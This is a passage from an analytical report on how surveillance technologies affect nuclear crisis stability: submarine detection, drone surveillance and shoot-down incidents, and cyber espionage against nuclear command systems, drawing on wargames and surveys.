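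Navies mainly listen for submarines with passive sonar, which picks up the sound of their machinery and propellers without sending out a signal. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged that China's Type 094 was noisy enough to be vulnerable even in shallow water. The quietest submarines are much harder to hear, so researchers have looked for other signs of their presence.

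A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a conventional magnetometer can detect a submarine with good magnetic shielding from a few hundred metres. A superconducting sensor that is 1,000 times as sensitive might detect it from a few kilometres, and a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit from perhaps ten. These ranges assume that operators can filter out natural variations in the Earth's field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the signals such sensors can measure.

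CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* suggests that quantum sensors could help navies track and target submarines. But if these sensors worked reliably at five kilometres, each could watch only about 79 square kilometres, so covering the American patrol area continuously would take nearly four million of them. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning the area just once a day would take 10,000 air drones flying at 120 kilometres an hour, or 100,000 undersea drones moving at 12 kilometres an hour.

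Radar satellites might detect the waves that a submarine's wake raises on the surface. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar could detect if its operators already knew where to point it. Fetter and Sankaran say that a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves.

Undersea drones could carry sensors closer to submarines, but seawater blocks most radio signals, and batteries limit a drone's range and speed. Bruce Jones of Brookings, a research institute, told O'Connor (2026) in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that these are basic problems of physics. The French research institute Ifri (2026) also found that uneven progress in component technologies limits what undersea drones can do now. Boeing's large Orca drone is about five years late, and DARPA's Manta Ray may not be operational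 for a decade. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could keep up with a missile submarine for long.

Some researchers nevertheless expect submarines to lose their ability to hide. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, describes a study led by the university's Roger Bradbury. The study looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the oceans would become broadly transparent and that measures to avoid detection would matter less. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that this could happen by the 2030s, with AI combining signals from transmitters and receivers on many ships, aircraft and drones.

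The most detailed recent challenge comes from Eli Sanchez, a researcher at MIT. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (SSBN is the US Navy's term for a nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine), he makes rough calculations for each proposed method. He finds that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not overcome the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and underwater lasers would need implausibly large advances. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), he finds that only AI analysis of passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

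His estimate of AI depends on unclassified research, and navies may have better software and much better recordings of one another's submarines. But software cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor, or reduce the amount of ocean to be searched. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. The Hoover Institution expects that new undersea technologies might matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s, if developers can solve substantial problems.

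Predictions that the ocean will become transparent are more convincing for small areas. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that NASA had once used layers of sensors to see everything in a patch of water about 25 miles off the coast, but that nobody could do this across a whole ocean. Graham and Singer write in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, in the western Pacific. Such a network could make nearby waters dangerous for American submarines without revealing those that patrol elsewhere. Fetter and Sankaran also think quantum magnetometers could be useful at narrow passages such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines.

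Submarines are most exposed near port. Ukraine says it damaged a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk with an underwater drone in 2025. Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) reports that the US Navy wants better protection for its missile submarines in harbour and as they sail out on the surface before diving.

### Why imperfect tracking is still frightening

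Suppose a state has ten launchers and its adversary has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. That requires about a 97 percent chance of success at each of three stages: finding the launcher, tracking it and hitting it. If the outcomes are independent, the adversary has about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of destroying all ten. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one launcher survives and might destroy a city. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten, the adversary would need about a 99 percent chance against each.

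The outcomes might not be independent. A successful decoy design could save several launchers, and an attacker who stole the dispersal plans might be able to destroy them all. If success against every launcher depended on the same thing, the attacker would have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten and a 10 percent chance of destroying none. Neither side would know in advance which calculation was more accurate.

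An attacker should find these odds terrible, but they are no comfort to the owner, which expects to lose nine of its ten launchers and has at least a one-in-three chance of losing all ten. The owner also has to guess how good the adversary's sensors are, which the adversary has every reason to keep secret. Press notes that even AI sceptics accept that AI will make states less confident that their forces would survive.

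The owner might respond by dispersing its launchers, but this could alarm the adversary, as in the earlier drone example. Larger nuclear powers face the same problem. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) argues that if Russia launched the Burevestnik early to protect it, much as it might disperse mobile missiles, this could either deter an adversary or raise tensions.

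The owner might also let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. An attacker could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. Or the owner might fire early, before it loses the weapons. Kroenig's objection to the "use or lose" argument applies here, since firing early would make sense only to a leader who thought an attack was almost certain. But a leader who has already dispersed the launchers and delegated authority has made it easier for a false alarm to cause a launch.

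China's history supports some of this scepticism. If Wu's model is right, China spent decades without an assured ability to retaliate, yet it neither fired early nor suffered a nuclear attack. Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. Press reads the recent record differently and says China has now begun to build a force that could reliably retaliate, as every other nuclear power had already tried to do. Governments can evidently live with vulnerability for a long time, but few seem willing to when they can afford an alternative.

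### Acting before a launch

Plans to stop a missile before it leaves the ground are called "left of launch" because planners draw the stages of an attack on a timeline from left to right. They can include bombing a launcher, jamming its communications or sabotaging it through a computer network. All of these actions require a government to predict a launch or at least notice the preparations.

Little public evidence exists about AI's role in these plans. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research programme, which Reuters revealed in 2018, to train software to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a nuclear missile. The programme also aimed to help track and target the missiles in a crisis. The American command responsible for defending the homeland has tested AI for strategic warning, such as detecting troops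 gathering near a border. None of this shows how accurate the predictions are, or whether the United States would attack based on one.

As with launch detection, developers can train the software on tests but not on a real nuclear attack. A crew preparing an attack might also take many of the same steps as one testing a missile, rehearsing a launch or moving the weapon to safety. Solid fuel makes attack preparations even harder to recognize because it removes the need to fuel the missile before launch, one of the longer and more visible steps.

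Under left-of-launch plans, a defensive dispersal of launchers could therefore trigger an attack. If North Korea believed that the United States would strike as soon as its launchers appeared ready, it might keep them hidden, which would calm the crisis. It might also conclude that it had very little time to use them once they left their shelters. CSIS's *Pathways to Escalation* cites game-theoretic modelling in which a crisis becomes less stable when conventional forces are better able to attack nuclear weapons.

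### When monitoring calms a crisis

Confirming that an adversary has not moved its missiles takes much less information than attacking them. An attacker must locate every launcher to within a few kilometres, while an observer checking for restraint might only need to count the launchers in their garrisons several times a day. The company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites already offer an average of six passes a day over a given place, weather permitting. According to Fetter and Sankaran, this kind of observation makes nuclear forces more predictable and surprise less likely, which reduces the worst-case assumptions that feed arms races.

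Launchers in a garrison are easy to find, which makes them easy to count but also easy to hit. A state can risk leaving them there only if it has other weapons that would survive an attack, or if it trusts the adversary not to strike.

Monitoring is most likely to be reassuring between the United States and Russia. Both have large and varied forces, and experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*. Even between these two, Fetter and Sankaran warn that if one side detected the other preparing to disperse bombers or submarines, it could be tempted to strike before they left.

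North Korea and the United States are at the other extreme. North Korea could prove its restraint by leaving its launchers where American satellites can see them, but it would then depend on the United States not to destroy them. South Korea adds to the pressure, even though it has no nuclear weapons. *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia* (Bowers, 2022) describes a seemingly escalating arms competition between the two Koreas.

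In 2010 China had good reason to fear that its mobile missiles would be found, and American surveillance of them would probably have alarmed China more than it reassured anyone. As China's nuclear force grows, the same surveillance should become less threatening, although China may not feel secure as soon as outside modellers think it should.

India and Pakistan are harder to classify. Each would struggle to destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons, but their missiles need only minutes to reach their targets. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel little more than three kilometres during a five-minute missile flight, so even an occasional sighting could help an attacker if it came at the right moment. Monitoring might calm a crisis between them if it showed launchers still in garrison, but a report that they had left could be very dangerous.

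## Sending drones close to an adversary

A government can fill some gaps in satellite coverage by sending a drone closer, but the other side may notice the drone and have to decide what it is. Experiments and a growing number of real shoot-downs are better evidence of how governments respond than the CSIS exercises are, at least where aircraft are involved.

### Air drones

A camera 100 kilometres from its target can make out objects a fifth the size of those it could make out from a satellite 500 kilometres up, because the smallest visible detail grows in proportion to distance. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a transmission is 25 times stronger at the nearer position. A low-orbit satellite crosses the sky in minutes, while a Global Hawk drone can circle for more than a day.

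A drone kept outside the border loses some of this advantage because it sees the ground at a shallow angle. From 18 kilometres up and 100 kilometres away, its line of sight slopes down at about ten degrees, so a 200-metre ridge would hide roughly a kilometre of level ground behind it, where crews could park launchers. The drone would have to fly closer, perhaps across the border, to see that ground.

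Large surveillance drones are fairly easy to find. A Global Hawk flies slowly, has a wider wingspan than a Boeing 737 and often broadcasts its position to other aircraft. But it can be much harder to work out why one has disappeared. In April 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February, the US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, the naval version of the Global Hawk, near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone broadcast an emergency code before it vanished from flight-tracking websites, and TWZ relayed reports that it had first sent the code for a lost link with its controllers. The Navy classed the loss as a mishap but withheld the location, according to The Express Tribune (2026), which reported no evidence that the drone came down in Iran. A pilot might have radioed an explanation, but even a drone's operators may know little about what happened after the link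 fails.

Small drones are hard to identify even after they are shot down. In September 2026 NATO jets destroyed a drone that had spent about half an hour in Lithuanian airspace. The Korea Times' *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that officials thought it had come from Belarus and was probably carrying explosives, but they did not say who had sent it or why. Four months earlier, a NATO jet had shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised and that Western officials had blamed Russian jamming for similar stray drones. A drone's presence over a country is therefore weak evidence that someone sent it there on purpose.

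Stealth may make the problem worse. CSIS expects owners of harder-to-detect drones to be tempted to send them on more intrusive missions. It also suggests that a defender surprised to find one may struggle to tell it from an attacking aircraft.

### Surface and undersea drones

A surface drone has a much narrower view because a camera on a five-metre mast can see only about eight kilometres to the horizon. But some models can stay at sea for months, watching ships under cloud and picking up their radio and radar signals.

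Nearby ships can find a surface drone by eye or radar and seize it without firing. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing away a Saildrone, a small American sailing drone with cameras, in the Persian Gulf. The Iranian crew let it go after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian warship seized two more in the Red Sea and released them the next day. Neither incident led to fighting.

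A warship's captain has good reason to fear an approaching drone boat, because Ukraine has sunk several Russian warships with explosive ones. At 40 knots, a boat would cover the last two kilometres in about 100 seconds, leaving the captain little time to find out its purpose. Some drone boats are harmless. PBS News (2026) reported that one rescued two American aviators near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, the first known US military rescue of its kind.

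Undersea drones can collect information that satellites cannot, including the sounds submarines make and the water's temperature and saltiness, which affect how far those sounds travel. The drones are hard to detect while submerged, but many have to surface to send their data, which is when other ships can most easily find them.

In December 2016, a Chinese navy vessel took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippines, while a US survey ship was trying to recover it. The United States protested publicly, and China returned the glider five days later. The incident made headlines around the world, contrary to what the CSIS players expected of undersea losses, because the Americans saw the seizure and announced it. A drone that disappears unseen is easier to deny, but its owner may not know whether the adversary has it.

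The glider was slow, unarmed and in open water, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen inside a submarine base. Since Ukraine's reported underwater attack on a Russian submarine in Novorossiysk, harbour defenders have had more reason to destroy an unknown drone before examining it.

### What changes when nobody is on board

CSIS warned that governments could be more willing to send drones, and their rivals more willing to shoot at them, because no pilot is at risk. But losing a drone leaves no crew dead or captured, so the sender can more easily accept the loss without retaliating.

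In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how people respond to the loss of a drone compared with the loss of a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 players with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that they had lost an unarmed MQ-1 drone, and three that they had lost an MC-12 plane and its crew of four. The scenarios were otherwise identical, and the teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

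All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. Players on those teams made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost crews.

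The drone teams still thought they had to respond, because inaction might invite further attacks. They proposed diplomatic protests, higher alert levels and shows of force. One team planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened military retaliation if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would put pilots within range of the air defences that had just shot down a drone, so a mild response to the first loss could make the next loss much more dangerous.

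The games compared a drone with an aircraft whose crew had died, so they could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose harsher responses to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

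Presidents have sometimes been more restrained than the teams in Lin-Greenberg's games. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American spy plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike. President Kennedy also did not order an attack when a Soviet missile killed the pilot of a U-2 spy plane over Cuba in 1962. Lin-Greenberg does not describe Katunia as a nuclear power, and leaders facing a nuclear power might hold back whether they lost a drone or a crewed aircraft. In that case, using a drone would make less difference than it did in the games.

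CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security, also covers the decisions to send an aircraft and to shoot one down. Respondents imagined a territorial dispute. Half answered questions about drones and half about crewed aircraft. These are the results for 259 Americans recruited online:

| Action | Approval if the aircraft is a drone | Approval if it has a crew |
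|---|---|---|
| Send it into disputed territory, with a 50 percent chance of losing it | Almost 52 percent | About 10 points lower |
| Shoot down the rival's aircraft | 72 percent | 45 percent |
| After losing one, shoot down the rival's next aircraft | 23 percent | 64 percent |

The gap in the first row is the least certain. CNAS calls it statistically significant, but with about 130 people in each group, a ten-point difference could plausibly be due to chance.

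A rough calculation, treating the survey's approval rates as if they were probabilities, shows how these effects might offset each other. About 17 percent of drone flights would lead to a shoot-down followed by retaliation (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29 percent of crewed flights (0.45 × 0.64). Each drone flight would be less dangerous, but a government that flew drones 1.7 times as often as it would have flown crewed aircraft would lose the whole benefit. Drones could easily increase the number of flights by that much.

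CNAS also surveyed 656 people recruited as experts, and their views on retaliation were close to those of the American public. The 263 Indian respondents answered differently. They were not significantly more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and they were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones in May 2025, so it is risky to assume that American attitudes apply there.

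Some governments have made it easier to fire on drones. Japan's defence ministry decided in 2023 that its forces could use weapons against drones even when not acting in self-defence, according to 9DASHLINE's *Grey-zone drones*. The country that sent the drone may not accept that shooting at it is legitimate. South China Morning Post's *Risk of a military clash rises in Taiwan Strait* reports that when Taiwan fired at a drone near its offshore islands in 2022, a retired Chinese air force specialist said that shooting directly at a drone was a military action whether or not the shot hit.

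### What happened after real shoot-downs

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone, presumably Russian, that had entered its airspace. Lin-Greenberg recounts that Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

NATO made a similar distinction in September 2025. Its forces shot down several of the more than a dozen Russian drones that entered Poland, according to New Statesman's *Russia's drones are getting closer* (2026). When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace that month, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, as MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes. Poland's prime minister still called the drone incident the closest his country had been to open conflict since the Second World War.

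Iran's shoot-down of an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019 is consistent with the idea that states are more willing to attack drones than crewed aircraft, and less likely to retaliate with lethal force when they lose one. WOAI (2019) reported that Iran said it had spared an American P-8 patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people on board. President Trump said he had stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand because killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

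Trump showed restraint, but the strike came close to going ahead. According to the USIP account, a senior official said planes were already in the air. Trump denied this in an interview cited in DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), saying he had not given final approval. If his advisers had expected fewer deaths, he might have let the strike go ahead. The United States and Iran also disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace, so each could accuse the other of breaking the law.

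The Black Sea collision in March 2023 involved two nuclear powers. Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone for 30 to 40 minutes, according to Breaking Defense, and dumped fuel on it. The Pentagon says one of the fighters then hit the drone's propeller, and the drone came down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. OPB's *The U.S. military releases footage of Black Sea drone crash* (2023) reports that the United States released the drone's video two days later. The United States did not retaliate militarily. The Russian pilots might have been more careful around a crewed plane, although they risked their own lives in this encounter.

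Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into wider conflicts. He also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who see little harm in losing a drone may start more confrontations. The cases above mostly support him, but the war with Iran is an important exception.

In late May 2026 Iran shot down another American drone. US Central Command (CENTCOM) called it an MQ-1, presumably the Army's version, since the Air Force had retired its own. Iran said the drone was over Iranian territorial waters, and the United States said it was over international waters. US aircraft then struck Iranian air defences and a drone control station. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) describes the strikes as a response to Iranian actions that "included" the shoot-down. Michigan Public's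 *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites* (2026) reports that Iran then fired missiles at American troops in Kuwait in response to a US attack.

About a week later, an Iranian drone hit a US Army helicopter. Investigators had not established whether this was deliberate, according to a US official cited in Axios' *Trump vows response after Iran downs U.S. helicopter* (2026). Both crew members survived, but the United States struck Iran again, as it had after the earlier loss of a drone with no crew on board. The two countries were at war under a shaky ceasefire, and the loss of the drone was not the only stated reason for the first strikes. But the case suggests that once fighting has begun, a government may treat the loss of a drone as one more reason to attack.

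### After Spider Web

In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and launched them at parked bombers. The operation, called Spider Web, used 117 drones that reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and it did an estimated $7 billion of damage, according to Wan (2026) in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*. Ukraine appeared to be targeting aircraft that had fired cruise missiles at it, but 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons, so the attack was counterforce in effect.

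A guard who saw a small drone over a bomber base might once have suspected a hobbyist or a spy. Now the guard must also consider that it may be the first of a hundred attack drones. Missile warning systems would not help, because drones launched nearby produce no rocket plume and may reach their targets within minutes. A base commander who waits to learn whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb may lose the bombers. The safest choice for the base is to shoot at the drone immediately and perhaps get the bombers into the air, but the other side could mistake the bombers' takeoff for preparation for an attack.

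The commander's superiors would also have to work out who sent the drones. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States in advance, but Wan points out that Russia could have concluded that Western countries were involved. That conclusion would matter because Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine covers aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support.

Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response to Spider Web, and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did neither. Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles, and it was already at war with Ukraine. A state with only two or three nuclear bases would have much more to fear if unidentified drones appeared over all of them during a crisis, even if the drones were only taking pictures.

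### Comparing the platforms

The table compares the platforms for surveillance in a crisis before fighting has begun. Its entries are judgments, and those for surface and undersea drones rest on only a few incidents. The target can matter more than the platform, since even a slow undersea glider would be alarming near a missile submarine.

| Platform | What it adds to satellites | Chance of discovery | Visibility of a loss | Likely response |
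|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large air drone | Hours of detailed images; faint radio signals | High near modern air defences | High, through wreckage, video and flight tracking | Harassment or shoot-down; the sender usually protests but may consider strikes |
| Small air drone | Close views of one site | Low at a distance, higher near a guarded base | High if it falls on land, though its owner may be unclear | Immediate fire, especially at a nuclear base |
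| Surface drone | Long watches on ships and their signals | High once a ship is nearby | Moderate; the other side can film it or tow it away | Seizure, or gunfire if it approaches a warship |
| Undersea drone | Underwater sounds and water conditions | Low when submerged, higher at the surface | Low unless someone recovers it and announces the find | Seizure and protest in open water; possible attack near a submarine base |

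## Collecting intelligence through cyber intrusion

A drone might show launchers leaving their garrison but not why. The crews' orders would help explain the move, and a government that breaks into the right computer network may be able to read them. But if the other side discovers the intrusion, it may be unable to tell whether the purpose was to read messages or to sabotage the system.

### What a network can reveal

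Cyber espionage means copying data from an adversary's computers without damaging them. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that it can supply information about military forces that a state could not plausibly get any other way, including the locations of mobile missiles. Cyber espionage can also be continuous, whereas the sharpest satellites pass over a given place only at intervals. Maintenance records might show how many launchers work, and messages between commanders might show whether they expect to attack or to be attacked. CSIS suggests that monitoring could have a calming effect by confirming an adversary's assurances that it has no aggressive intent. But a government that learned this from stolen messages could not easily explain how it knew without revealing its access.

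The information an intruder finds may be incomplete. A state can choose not to track its own mobile missiles, and Acton notes that only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows its location. Leaders may also make the important decisions in person and write nothing down until they send the order. Even a genuine order may be out of date, because a commander can cancel it a few hours later. An attack plan in a staff officer's files is weak evidence that a state intends to attack, since armed forces write plans for many wars they never intend to start.

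The adversary may also have discovered the intrusion and left the connection open to feed the intruder false messages. An analyst who assumes stolen messages are more likely to be true than public ones would be easy to mislead.

Good access takes a long time to build. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) argues that a state that waits for a crisis before preparing a serious cyberattack has almost certainly started too late. Deep espionage needs much of the same groundwork. Officials in a crisis will therefore mostly be deciding what to do with access their agencies already have. They can keep reading, go deeper into the network, or withdraw before someone notices the intrusion.

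### Why the victim cannot tell spying from sabotage

Most serious cyberattacks begin with what looks like spying, because attackers have to learn how a network works before they can do much damage. The US military calls this stage operational preparation of the environment. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, followed months or possibly years of reconnaissance. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began by collecting information and only later turned to an attack. If so, an investigator could have correctly identified the early intrusion as espionage and still failed to predict the blackout.

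Defenders do have some clues to an intruder's purpose. The control system of a power station holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. A burst of communication between implanted code and its operators might mean an attack is near, but routine collection can produce the same burst. Acton adds that it takes time to work out what malware can do. Even if investigators prove that it can only copy files, until they find and close the security hole it came through, the intruder could use that hole to send in destructive code.

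The intruder cannot easily reassure the victim either. If it said it was only reading logistics messages, it would tell the victim where to look, and the victim would have no reason to believe that the intruder's purpose would stay the same.

A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it usually learns whether camouflage has hidden its launchers only if someone attacks them. Even if it accepts that the intruder is only spying, it may fear that the stolen data will help an adversary destroy its missiles. The discovery is also likely to come during a crisis, because defenders search harder then. They may find an intruder who has been there for years, but until they establish when the intruder got in, the intrusion will look like part of the crisis.

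In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The general in charge of information operations on the Joint Staff worried that the intruders could disrupt a deployment. American officials had time to find out that the intruders were teenagers, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A government that found malware in its nuclear command system during a confrontation might have only hours to decide which of several plausible suspects was responsible.

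An intruder might also reach nuclear systems by accident. Malware aimed at a conventional network can spread, and it is hard to isolate a nuclear network completely. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the two sets of networks may be connected. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, adds that modern intelligence networks have many sensors but process the data in a few centres, which serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Someone who broke into such a centre to follow a conventional war could end up inside the nuclear warning system. Separating the networks would reduce that danger, but Schneider thinks it would also make attackers more certain of what they were hitting, and so more tempted to attack on purpose.

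Fear of a cyber intrusion can do harm even when none has occurred. A good cyberattack is hard to detect, so a government that considers its rival highly skilled could reasonably suspect one without any evidence. Operators might blame hackers when an old component fails, especially if they would otherwise be blamed. A worried government might then remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case hackers use them to block an authorised one. It might also delegate launch authority. Both steps would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

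### The secrecy problem

Nuclear weapons deter because the other side knows about them, and an enemy who has seen a state's missiles on parade is not much better able to stop them. Cyber weapons, however, lose most of their value once the target knows about them. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) call this the "cyber commitment problem" and argue that it becomes dangerous when the target is a nuclear command system.

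Suppose State A and State B both believe B would have a 90 percent chance of retaliating if A attacked. A then secretly breaks into B's command network and concludes that the chance has fallen to 10 percent. A now sees little reason to give way in a crisis. B still relies on the old figure, so it expects A to give way and refuses to compromise. If A revealed the intrusion, B might back down, but B would also repair the network and A would lose its advantage. A therefore stays silent, and B takes risks it would avoid if it knew the truth.

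Gartzke and Lindsay expect a crisis to unfold differently depending on whether A has actually penetrated B's systems and what B notices.

| What B notices | If A has not got in | If A has got in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | High risk of war, because B overestimates its strength |
| An apparent intrusion that it cannot fix | A can bluff, or B may fire early | A can coerce B, or B may fire early |
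| An apparent intrusion that it believes it has fixed | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Most writers on this subject worry that the target of an intrusion will discover it and panic. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they consider an undiscovered intrusion more dangerous, because a state that learns of its own weakness has at least some reason to compromise.

The Cold War offers a partial example. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, an American programme called Canopy Wing included ways to block Soviet military communications just before an attack. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay, 2020) says that the Soviets learned of such a programme from a spy in NATO and changed their communications protocols. The United States therefore lost some of its advantage through disclosure, as the theory predicts. But the case does not show that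 a hidden advantage makes leaders bolder in a crisis.

The theory also depends on A's trust in its exploit. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best delay a launch, because a state with enough time could find other ways to fire its weapons. If A agreed, it would have less reason to stand firm. The theory fits sabotage better than spying, since reading B's messages does not stop B from retaliating. But if the messages reveal where B's launchers are, A gains a similar hidden advantage.

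### How players used an exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, the wargame series by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, tested how such an advantage might affect decisions. The 580 players, 71 percent of them American, formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

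The designers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a cyber tool that would probably disable the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had a similar tool to use against them. Others had both or neither.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
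|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 82 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 92 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None supplied | 0 |
| Neither | 28 percent | None supplied | 0 |

About 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and every team that did had an exploit. If the four groups were of similar size and the exploit made no difference, the chance of this happening would be well under 1 percent. The gap between 21 and 11 percent amounts to a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

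Teams with a cyber exploit trusted it too much, given that their instructions described its effects as uncertain. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis. Many players considered it less escalatory because it was covert, but it also encouraged other attacks. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned to use an exploit, and 19 of those combined it with other means, such as air strikes.

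Vulnerability mostly made players more careful. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said in the first crisis that it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. But some of these teams planned to automate retaliation or give junior commanders launch authority. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if there had been no nuclear attack.

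These results support part of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, because a secret advantage made teams bolder. The games could not show whether the other side, unaware of the exploit, would have stood firm, because nobody played the other side. The exploit was also far more powerful than a real one would probably be. Schneider and her colleagues made it this powerful so that, if it had no effect, they could rule out weakness as the reason.

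A bigger limitation for intelligence collection is that the games involved only sabotage. The designers told vulnerable teams exactly what the neighbour's tool could do, so no team had to decide whether an unexplained intruder was a spy. The results are useful evidence about what officials might do with access to a nuclear command system, but the games did not test Acton's warning that the victim might mistake spying for an attack.

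The wargame results also contrast with those of the CSIS exercises, in which players often refused even to spy on an adversary's command system. The wargame teams faced an invasion and a possible nuclear attack, which probably explains much of the difference. A ban on sabotage imposed early in a crisis may therefore not survive if the crisis gets worse.

### Does the peacetime record apply?

States routinely break into one another's networks without going to war. In a paper published during the first Trump administration, the Cato Institute concluded that cyber operations had not led to escalation up to that point. Schneider's 2026 review finds the same pattern in studies of real incidents, wars, wargames and surveys. In one survey that Buchanan and Cunningham cite, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage.

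Governments have also responded with fair restraint to intrusions that alarmed them. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers stole data from unclassified American networks in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. The deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", but the United States responded by hacking into Russian computers to learn more, not by using force.

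It is much less clear that governments would react this way to an intruder in a nuclear command system, especially during a crisis. Most of the known cases involve companies, civilian agencies or ordinary military networks, and nearly all took place outside a crisis between nuclear powers. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. Wan adds that a government might respond with force to the combined effect of small incidents it tolerates individually.

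Leaders would still have some reasons to hold back. They may be unsure who the intruder is, and retaliation could start a war that does far more harm than the intrusion. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed". They found that Chinese writers recognised how hard it is to tell preparation from attack but did not discuss how this could cause escalation. The United States and China had no crisis communication channel specifically for cyber incidents.

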